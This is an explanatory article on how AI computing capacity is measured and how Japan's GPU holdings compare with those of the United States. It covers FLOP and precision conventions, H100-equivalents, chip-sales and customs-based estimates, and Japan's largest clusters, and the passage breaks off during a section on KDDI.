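# The gap in AI computing capacity between Japan and the United States

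## GPUs, training runs and what counts as a country's computing capacity

The gap in AI computing capacity between Japan and the United States is the difference in how much computing the two countries can do to build and run AI models. Developers train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's capacity. Japan has far less, and people disagree about what it should do. Some want it to build at scale, so that its own developers can train general models that compete with the best American ones. Others want it to rely on American capacity, renting chips and models and concentrating on using them. Still others want it to build a modest amount of capacity for fields where Japanese industry is already strong, such as robotics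 and manufacturing.

The argument relies heavily on figures for "compute", which can mean either calculating capacity or an amount of calculation done. These figures are easy to misread without some knowledge of the hardware.

### Why AI needs GPUs, and why the GPUs need a network

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, a job that repeats the same arithmetic over millions of pixels. Neural networks, the software behind nearly all current AI, also repeat the same arithmetic many times. A network stores what it has learned as a very long list of numbers, and both training it and using it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does only a few of those multiplications at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,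 trace the current era of AI to the years 2010 to 2012, when researchers first trained neural networks on GPUs.

"GPU" is a convenient word for all AI chips, though some, such as Google's TPU, did not develop from graphics chips. The reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000 apiece. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

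One GPU would take far too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, with a network fast enough for the chips to work on one job. A training run, the calculation that turns data into a model, proceeds in steps. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data or its slice of the model, and then the GPUs exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same updated model. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for those results.

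Inside one server, Nvidia's NVLink connection moves 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100. Traffic between servers uses a slower network, which builders spend a lot of money to speed up. ABCI 3.0, the AI supercomputer that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) runs for outside users, has the usual design. It has 766 servers with eight GPUs each, 6,128 in all, and every GPU has its own network adapter of about 25 gigabytes per second (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, *ABCI 3.0*, 2024). The network has "full bisection bandwidth", which means that any two halves of the machine can exchange data at full speed.

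The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assume that it achieves 15% to 35% of its peak speed in the main phase of training, less than they would normally expect.

Chips spread across a country cannot easily be used as one large machine. The largest clusters had passed 100,000 chips by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Sixteen copies of ABCI 3.0 at separate sites in Japan would have about that many chips in total, but they could not easily handle the same training runs as a single cluster of that size.

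### Training, experiments and inference

AI companies use a small part of their computing capacity for the training runs that produce finished models. Before those runs, they carry out small trials, test new ideas, generate artificial training data and train whole models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

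Companies also use computing capacity for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 computing at roughly half research and development and half inference. If the 2024 share for final training runs still held, only about a twentieth of the company's computing went into the runs that produced its released models.

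Training and inference suit different hardware. A large training run needs one big, tightly connected block of chips for weeks. Inference splits into many small jobs that can run on scattered machines, and it continues for as long as customers use the model. A Japanese data centre fully occupied by chatbot traffic counts towards Japan's computing capacity, but it doesn't help a Japanese developer who needs several thousand connected GPUs next month.

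AI companies also compete with other users for computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five American developers with the most computing capacity probably had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and ordinary cloud customers each use a good part of the rest.

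### FLOP, precision and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of them that a chip does per second. A training run has a size in FLOP, and a cluster has a speed in FLOP/s. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s, one petaFLOP/s, does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A thousand petaFLOP/s make an exaFLOP/s, the unit in which most national figures come. (Many writers put "FLOPS" for the speed, which does not help.)

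A speed in FLOP/s means little until one knows the precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. Weather and physics simulations usually need 64 bits. Neural networks put up with much rougher numbers, and the common formats in AI have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed. These are Nvidia's figures for a single H100, in teraFLOP/s (thousandths of a petaFLOP/s):

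| Bits per number | Peak that Nvidia lists | Peak without skipping zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 34 or 67, depending on the type of calculation | the same |
| 16 | 1,979 | 989 |
| 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The last column concerns the H100's ability to skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's larger figures assume that half of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. Most training doesn't meet that condition, so careful comparisons use the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping. Press releases can still give the same chip's peak speed as 34 or 3,958 trillion operations per second, depending on which line of the data sheet they use.

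A national machine's rated capacity depends on which peak figure is used for each GPU. Takano and colleagues rate ABCI 3.0 at 415 petaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 6,220 with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit total is about one petaFLOP/s per GPU, the dense figure. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on a British supercomputer, lists each H100 at about four, the 8-bit figure with the sparsity shortcut. ABCI 3.0 uses the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, so by the British paper's method the same machine would be rated at roughly 24 exaFLOP/s instead of 6.2.

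Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) measures computing capacity by 16-bit speed, excluding the gain from skipping zeros, in its guidance for cloud firms that apply for subsidies, *クラウドプログラムの安定供給確保に係る供給確保計画の事前申請における留意事項について*. A firm whose new capacity opens between late 2025 and March 2028 must plan for at least 7.5 exaFLOP/s, or about 7,600 H100s.

To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. For *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so 10,000 H100s and 10,000 TPUv7s together make about 33,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is widely used for both training and inference. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance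 depends on much more than peak speed. The difference can be large. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times.

Chips also take time to get from the factory into use. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Announced projects are even further from use. Only installed capacity, meaning chips that have been delivered and are working, can be used for training today.

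### Four meanings of "Japan's compute"

Even with a perfect count of working chips, "Japan's chips" can mean those located in Japan, those that Japanese firms own, those that Japanese developers use (including chips they rent abroad), or those whose use the Japanese government can direct.

In a hypothetical case, an American cloud company owns 10,000 GPUs in a Tokyo data centre. Japanese developers rent 3,000 of them, and foreign customers rent the other 7,000. The Japanese developers also rent 2,000 GPUs in Oregon. The Japanese government has paid for 500 of the Tokyo GPUs and chosen the start-ups that may use them. Japan would have 10,000 GPUs by location, none by ownership, 5,000 by use and 500 by government direction. All four figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as Japan's GPU count.

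Real arrangements are just as mixed. In early 2024 METI secured computing for the first round of GENIAC, its support programme for Japanese developers of large general-purpose models. METI's notice on computing resources, *計算リソースについて*, lists H100 chips on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with up to 60 servers (480 GPUs) per company for about three months, but does not give their location. The users were Japanese, much of the money was public, and the cloud provider was American.

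Chips can also be in Japan and run by a Japanese company while customers reach them through an American company's software. In 2026 Microsoft announced that Japanese providers would offer GPU computing in Japan through Azure, with the data staying in the country. SoftBank's chief executive spoke of customers using SoftBank's machines from inside Azure, while the head of Sakura Internet, the other partner, said only that his company was exploring the possibility.

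Ownership and location matter partly because different governments can claim legal authority over the same data centre. Richardson and colleagues set out the two main grounds for such claims, which are the data centre's location and its operator's home country. In their set of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. A legal claim alone does not give a government control, which also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

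Chips that the government can direct are probably the hardest to count. ABCI belongs to a public institute, which decides who gets time on it. The government has much less control over subsidised private clouds. METI pays up to a third of a large firm's eligible costs, or up to half for a smaller one. In return, it asks for plans to serve at least 100 users, a main management base in Japan, and prices below the market rate for start-ups. It also favours applicants who will serve Japanese model developers outside their own corporate group. These conditions give the ministry influence over a firm's plans, but its guidance doesn't include a right to choose who uses the chips.

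### Supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions

Capacity also comes in different forms, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) separates them when comparing countries. Public supercomputers serve researchers and public bodies under access rules. Private clusters belong to companies that use them for their own models and services. A cloud region is a local group of data centres from which a provider rents out computing to any paying customer.

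Scientific supercomputers, company clusters and cloud regions cannot simply be added together for a national total, because their capacity is reported in different units. Operators of scientific supercomputers often quote 64-bit speed, and Japan's Fugaku, built for simulation, has no GPUs. Companies seldom publish a full inventory of their clusters. Cloud capacity is usually reported as a number of regions, which does not show how many GPUs they contain. A University of Oxford census, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 cloud regions, only 132 of which had AI chips.

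Access to computing capacity also differs. Before the latest upgrade, ABCI had about 0.8 exaFLOP/s, shared by some 3,000 users, according to slides by METI official Suginoo (杉之尾). The slides add that the most advanced AI models seemed to have used at least ten times that capacity. Takano and colleagues promise looser limits on the size and length of jobs on ABCI 3.0 so that a few demanding projects can use large blocks of it. For the 2025 round of GENIAC, which is publicly funded, METI told developers to find their own computing and barred them from buying it from public research institutes or national universities, which would seem to rule out ABCI.

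The forms overlap, too, so a simple sum would count some chips twice. SoftBank (2026) sells time on its GPUs as a cloud service, so the same machines are both a private cluster and a cloud. If customers can also reach them through Azure, they may be counted a third time as American cloud capacity in Japan. Sakura Internet's *マネージドHPCクラスタサービスさくらONE* advertises a "managed supercomputer" that customers can book by the day, with a minimum of 30 days and a maximum of 55 servers. Its design comes from a machine that ranked 49th in the world in June 2025 on the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed.

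## How national AI computing capacity is measured

Every national total for AI chips is an estimate. Researchers have used benchmark results, press reports, company accounts, customs records and satellite images, and their totals differ enough that it matters which one a newspaper cites.

### The TOP500 and Fugaku

The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, is the oldest of these measures. Operators who want a place on it run the LINPACK benchmark, in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, and the organisers rank the entries by measured speed. Most figures in this field are instead peak speeds taken from data sheets.

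Fugaku, the supercomputer that Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN built in Kobe, ranked first on four consecutive TOP500 lists, from June 2020 to November 2021. It reached 442 petaFLOP/s with about 159,000 Fujitsu-designed general-purpose processors and no GPUs. The American machine Frontier replaced it in first place in 2022.

Fugaku led the TOP500 supercomputer ranking for two years, but the ranking is based on 64-bit performance and is a poor guide to AI computing capacity. Fugaku had taken first place from Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. Fugaku was about three times as fast at 64 bits, but Summit had the higher peak at 16 bits, which matters more for neural networks, at about 3.5 exaFLOP/s against roughly 2.1. Japan's ABCI 3.0 also has a lower 64-bit peak than Fugaku (415 petaFLOP/s against 537) but nearly three times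 its 16-bit peak. Software was another problem for Fugaku's users, because AI developers had written most of their training code for Nvidia's GPUs and Fugaku has no GPUs.

The TOP500 also depends on who takes part. Entry is voluntary, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* treats the list as too incomplete for tracking AI hardware. In March 2025, the top machine on the list, the US government's El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that the AI company xAI had built in Memphis and had not entered. The speed of the list's fastest machine grew by a factor of about 1.45 per year from 1994 to 2023, while the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 per year from 2019 to 2025. Over five years, these rates produce increases of about sixfold and a hundredfold.

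### Counting known clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors tried to avoid relying on voluntary entries by searching for systems themselves. They ran web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract system names from the articles, and added machines from existing lists. They then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand. They counted a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it opened. They found about 500 such systems from 2019 to 2025. Where the owner had not reported a speed, they multiplied the number of chips by the chip's peak speed.

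In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind "Trends in AI Supercomputers", and China had about 15%. The paper describes the roles of Japan, Britain and Germany as marginal. Epoch AI's summary of the data for May 2025 also describes Japan, Germany and France as marginal.

The researchers estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the capacity that existed, so their totals are far too low. The American systems in the data came to 850,000 H100-equivalents, but the true figure was probably between 4 and 9 million. Country shares are more reliable than totals, provided that the missing machines are spread across countries roughly like the ones the researchers found. They checked the shares against other data and consider them robust, though they are unsure about some of the history. For example, they can't tell whether China's share really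 rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell, as it appears to in the data.

The details of the method matter more for Japan because its share of the market is small. The census covers governments better than companies, and includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Since a public machine like ABCI is one of Japan's better-known systems, this bias probably makes Japan look a little larger than it is. The 1% rule makes Japan look smaller by excluding smaller clusters. By March 2025 a new cluster needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to count, and the threshold rises as the largest system grows. The largest data centre in late 2026 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a new copy of ABCI 3.0 would have less than half the performance needed to qualify.

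The choice of precision also changes the result. The American systems in the census had a little under five times the performance of the Chinese ones when measured in 16-bit speed, but nearly eight times when measured in H100-equivalents. The conversion to H100-equivalents gives a lower value to chips that can't use 8-bit numbers, and China's systems presumably had more of those.

Epoch AI, which hosted the data, has since discontinued the census and sends users to a database of individual data centres.

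### Chip sales and chip owners

A few companies design nearly all the world's AI chips, so it is easier to count chips when they are sold than to find them afterwards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an average price to estimate the number sold. For the H100 in 2024 it assumes a price between $25,000 and $32,000, so $1 billion of sales corresponds to 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

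Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments can be checked against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The total number of chips is close to Huang's, but the total computing capacity is further off, because a Blackwell chip has more capacity than a Hopper chip. The estimates for other companies are less well supported. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's chip partner, and an estimate of what the parts cost. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

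This method gives the best world totals:

| Date | H100-equivalents sold since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | about 12 million |
| September 2025 | about 16 million |
| December 2025 | about 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | about 31 million |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI, and the last is calculated from its growth rate. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The total given in January by The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) was probably based on sales up to the previous autumn.

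Published growth rates vary for a similar reason. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the capacity of the whole stock of chips has grown about 3.3 times per year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times per year since 2024. The two rates are compatible because a stock that starts from almost nothing grows faster than sales for a while and then slows to match them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total that all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

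Sales figures don't show where a chip went or whether it still works. Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts three to six years, so some chips sold in 2022 may already be out of use.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each buyer owns, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%.

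The explorer's other named owners are large American cloud companies and xAI. Japanese owners are therefore in the remainder, along with French and Saudi ones, and the model has no figure for Japan. It also counts chips by owner, not by location or user, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

### Customs records

Customs records help show where AI chips end up. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them cross a border on their way to a data centre. In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines those records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing capacity supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

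The American share was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the explorer's results.

Epoch AI's summary has no separate figure for Japan, but it limits what that figure could be. The United States and China together account for about 82%, which leaves about 18% for Japan, Europe, the Gulf, India, South Korea, Southeast Asia and everyone else. Even if Japan had received half of that, which is far more than seems plausible, the United States would have received eight times as much as Japan.

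The estimated size of the gap depends mostly on how accurately Japan's capacity is counted. Estimates of the American share range from the 54% that Richardson and colleagues cite to 78% for the newest chips, and the higher figure is less than one and a half times the lower. Japan's share is so small that counting or missing one large site could change it substantially.

Customs forms record values and broad product categories, so researchers have to estimate how many AI chips a shipment of "servers" contained. Goods may also move on to another country after clearing customs. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI reads the difference as a sign of smuggling, and it also means that a simple count of Malaysia's imports would include chips that are now in China. Japan probably has less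 trouble with this kind of diversion.

China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing capacity. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the capacity, because it relies on slower models and American export controls keep the best ones out. By those figures, the average chip in China has a little over half the peak speed of the average chip worldwide. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American limits, has about 15% of the peak speed of an H100. Analysts quoted by Reuters put 2024 shipments of the H20 at about a million, equivalent to some 150,000 H100s. Japanese companies can buy Nvidia's full-speed chips, so Japan's two shares should be closer together, though older hardware would still lower its share of capacity.

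The main methods give these shares:

| Method | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census of clusters, March 2025 | Known large clusters, by location | about 75% | about 15% |
| Ownership model, end of 2025 | Chips sold, by owner | 71% for five companies | just over 5% |
| Customs records, 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips supplied, by destination | 72% | about 10% |

The American figures agree partly by coincidence, because American companies also own chips abroad and foreign companies own chips in the United States. The Chinese figures differ mostly because the methods count different things.

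The ownership model leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates in a separate report that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China's total would therefore be about 2 million, a tenth of the world's 20 million, which is in line with the customs figure.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher number, 2.8 million, which includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. One writer added up every chip that China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented. Another estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need for training and daily use. They compared results only at the end and had nearly the same answer, but they consider it accurate only to within an order of magnitude. This is probably the most careful published estimate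 of a single country's total, which suggests that any figure for Japan is also imprecise.

### Buildings, satellite images and permits

The crudest national comparisons count data centres, which are easier to find than chips. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026: 5,427 data centres in the United States and 222 in Japan, or about 24 to 1. By this count, Britain (523) is ahead of China (449), and the Netherlands (298) is ahead of Japan. According to the index, the number of data centres doesn't show computing power, since one very large site can have more computing power than many small ones.

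Rankings of cloud capacity are a little better as a measure. TechRadar's *Northern Virginia still leads global data center capacity* reports that Tokyo dropped out of Synergy Research Group's list of the 20 largest markets for hyperscale data centres in 2026. But that capacity serves every kind of cloud work, not just AI. It also grew 36% worldwide in a year, so Tokyo's capacity could have grown considerably and the city could still have dropped off the list.

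Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes how to estimate the power used by a site's computers from its cooling equipment. Chips turn electricity into heat, which has to be removed, usually by large fans outside the building or on the roof. Analysts find a site through news or permits, buy satellite pictures, and count the cooling units and their fans. A formula fitted to hundreds of commercial products converts those counts into cooling capacity. Dividing this capacity by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies gives the power that goes to the computers.

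A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and a formula using these figures gives 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water capacity, as stated in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same number. Satellite pictures can also show whether a company has built what it announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them for that reason, as an independent check on permits and company publications.

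The next step, converting electricity into computing capacity, is less reliable. Analysts divide the site's power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, and then multiply by the chip's peak speed. They often don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from the owner and the opening date. The chip type greatly affects the estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about 790.

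Epoch AI thinks that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It reports that it once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method relies on visible fans, so it can't estimate the power of Amazon's standard data centres, which have none.

Epoch AI's database had 99 sites in early December 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that they held 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad, but it acknowledges that it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts. These omissions have a modest effect on the American total but could exclude most of Japan's capacity. At Abilene's density, a 50-megawatt site would hold about 62,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many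 as ABCI 3.0.

### Two totals that look impossible

A 2025 ranking credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a report on the ranking in the Croatian magazine Mreža, adds that the top ten countries had 79 million combined, in 496 clusters, and cites Epoch AI's data. However, Epoch AI estimated the world total at about 15 million in January 2026.

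The ranking almost certainly counted planned sites. Its number of clusters is close to the 500 or so in Epoch AI's discontinued census, which lists planned systems alongside working ones and has a column for status. A total of all the rows therefore includes machines that may open years later or never. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data but charted existing clusters up to July 2025 separately from planned ones up to 2030. The census also marks systems that replace or extend earlier ones, and a sum that ignores these marks could count some chips twice.

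The electricity required also suggests that the total of 39.7 million H100-equivalents includes planned sites. Even at Abilene's density, that many would need about 32 gigawatts for the computers alone, while the AI Index puts all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, cooling included. The article doesn't explain how TRG Datacenters, which it credits with part of the data, calculated the total, so the inclusion of planned sites remains an inference, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits.

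A summer 2026 estimate of the world's AI capacity is also hard to reconcile with an earlier one. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 sites in Epoch AI's database represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million, whereas Epoch AI had put it at around 20 million two months earlier.

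Timing explains part of the difference. The 20 million figure counts chips sold by the end of December 2025, and the stock had reached about 31 million by mid-2026, which still leaves 13 million unexplained. Allowing for installation time widens the gap, because the chips running in July would mostly be those sold by the end of March, about 25 million.

The rest probably comes from mixing two definitions. Liang's 12 million covers sites that were running or under construction, whereas the 27% is a share of deployed capacity. Epoch AI regularly publishes the share of the world's deployed capacity that its database covers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave about 15% at launch, and the figure was 46% by December 2026. If 25 million H100-equivalents were running in July, 27% would be about 7 million, and the other 5 million would be capacity still under construction.

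The December data support this reading. According to Epoch AI, the 99 sites have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. At the densities of New Carlisle and Abilene, that is 12 to 19 million H100-equivalents. Dividing by 46% gives a world total of 27 to 42 million. The total grows every quarter, so it can't have been 44 million five months earlier. The wide range around the 46% weakens this argument somewhat, and it also makes chip sales a much better basis for a world total than dividing the sites' capacity by a percentage.

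### What peak speed leaves out

Nearly all of these methods rely on a chip's peak speed, which is the speed it could reach if its data were always ready. Often the data aren't ready, because a language model answering a request has to read its parameters and what it has processed so far in the conversation from memory. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of that time waiting. The H20 has the opposite balance, with 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory (96 gigabytes against 80), so a count in H100-equivalents understates its value for inference.

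Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working through a long task. The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) that the system has already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new ones. The score therefore depends on memory size and speed, the links between chips and support for low-precision number formats, as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, matches eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for this kind of work.

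Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents can distort comparisons between a country with new chips and one with older ones. According to Epoch AI's model, 766 Blackwell GB300s, which would fit in eleven of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, could handle the same load of agent requests as all the H200s in ABCI 3.0. If American companies have bought Blackwell chips faster than Japanese companies, the gap in H100-equivalents is smaller than the gap in capacity for running agents.

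The index does not account for software. When Epoch AI tested it on the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. Software matters even more for chips that fewer developers use. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing capacity in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that the rating may not match real performance.

The H100-equivalent also does not measure networking. Epoch AI notes that its old census counted some clusters in full even though they lacked the connections that the most demanding AI jobs need.

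A count of H100-equivalents does not measure how heavily the chips are used. To estimate the size of machine that a large training run needs, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that a cluster delivers 40% of its peak performance on average. The data centres in Epoch AI's current database typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. National totals ignore such differences, so a half-empty Japanese cloud and a fully booked American cluster with the same chips count equally.

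## How far apart Japan and the United States are now

The machines for which Japanese operators have disclosed chip counts total about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, a single data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.1 million in November 2026. Both figures are fairly reliable, but a comparison of the two countries as a whole is much less so, because American cloud companies also run GPUs in Japan and there seems to be no public count of them.

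### Installed GPU systems in Japan

The table covers the four largest blocks of GPUs with known chip counts. Each H100-equivalent figure is the block's 16-bit speed, the measure that the operators and METI use, divided by the H100's 0.989 petaFLOP/s. Using 8-bit speeds would give almost the same result for these chips. The power figures are estimates based on Nvidia's ratings of about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s or H200s, about 14 for one with eight B200s, and about 130 for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs.

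| System | Chips working | 16-bit exaFLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Power of servers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 (AIST) | 6,128 H200 | 6.2 | 6,100 | 8 MW | January 2025 |
| SoftBank, older clusters | over 2,000 Ampere, 4,000 Hopper and 4,000 B200 | 13.7 | 13,900 | 14 MW | 2023 to July 2025 |
| SoftBank, GB200 racks | 1,224 Blackwell | 3.1 | 3,100 | 2 MW | December 2025 |
| Sakura Internet | about 2,840 H100, 1,072 H200, 1,500 B200 | 7.2 | 7,300 | 8 MW | 2024 to February 2026 |
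| Total | about 23,000 | 30.2 | 30,400 | 32 MW | |

In June 2025, ABCI 3.0 ranked fourth in the world on HPL-MxP, a variant of the LINPACK benchmark that allows most of the computation to be done at lower precision. AIST reports a score of 2.36 exaFLOP/s, or 38% of the machine's peak 16-bit speed.

SoftBank Corp., the telecoms company, has the most GPUs of the four. Its computing capacity grew from 0.7 exaFLOP/s in September 2023 to 4.7 in October 2024 and 13.7 in July 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). SB Intuitions, a subsidiary that trains the Sarashina Japanese language models, was the first user of the newest cluster. The "over 10,000 GPUs" are spread across several machines, including CHIE-2, CHIE-3 and CHIE-4, which have separate entries in the TOP500. CHIE-2 and CHIE-3 have the same 64-bit peak, which works out at a little over 2,000 H100s each. CHIE-4 has the 4,000 or so B200s.

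CHIE-4 is Japan's largest known AI cluster by peak 16-bit performance, at about 9 exaFLOP/s or 9,100 H100-equivalents, although ABCI 3.0 has more chips. According to SoftBank (2025), CHIE-4 ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world on the HPL-MxP benchmark in November 2025, but third in Japan on the TOP500, which measures 64-bit performance.

The GB200 system came later and is still mostly a plan. It started with 1,224 GPUs in 17 racks and is designed to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs with 10.6 exaFLOP/s (SoftBank, 2025). The planned figures imply about 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, so the table lists 3.1 exaFLOP/s for the first 1,224. In May 2026 SoftBank began a trial of a GPU cloud that uses the same type of rack, with a full launch planned for October. It did not announce any more GPUs, and ServerNews noted that it had not said which of its data centres the cloud would use.

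The Sakura Internet figures come from the company's annual results presentation, *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026). Sakura installed its GPUs in five batches. The last batch was about 1,100 B200s, which one large Japanese company began using in February 2026.

Akimoto (秋元, 2025), a METI official, reported in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* that subsidised cloud projects had installed about 9.8 exaFLOP/s in Japan by the end of March 2025. At that point SoftBank had 4.7 and Sakura Internet about 2.8, which leaves about 2.3 for all the other subsidised firms together. The table is therefore unlikely to have missed a large subsidised cluster from before that date.

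### KDDI, GMO, Highreso and other smaller operators

The main doubt about the domestic operators concerns KDDI, another telecoms company, which opened an AI data centre in January 2026 in a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka. KDDI reused the factory's power and cooling equipment and built the centre in half a year, with systems such as the GB200 NVL72. The site can draw 48 megawatts from the grid and offers Japanese customers GPU time and Google's Gemini model, according to The Japan News' *KDDI Opens AI Data Center at Former Sharp Plant in Osaka Prefecture* (2026).

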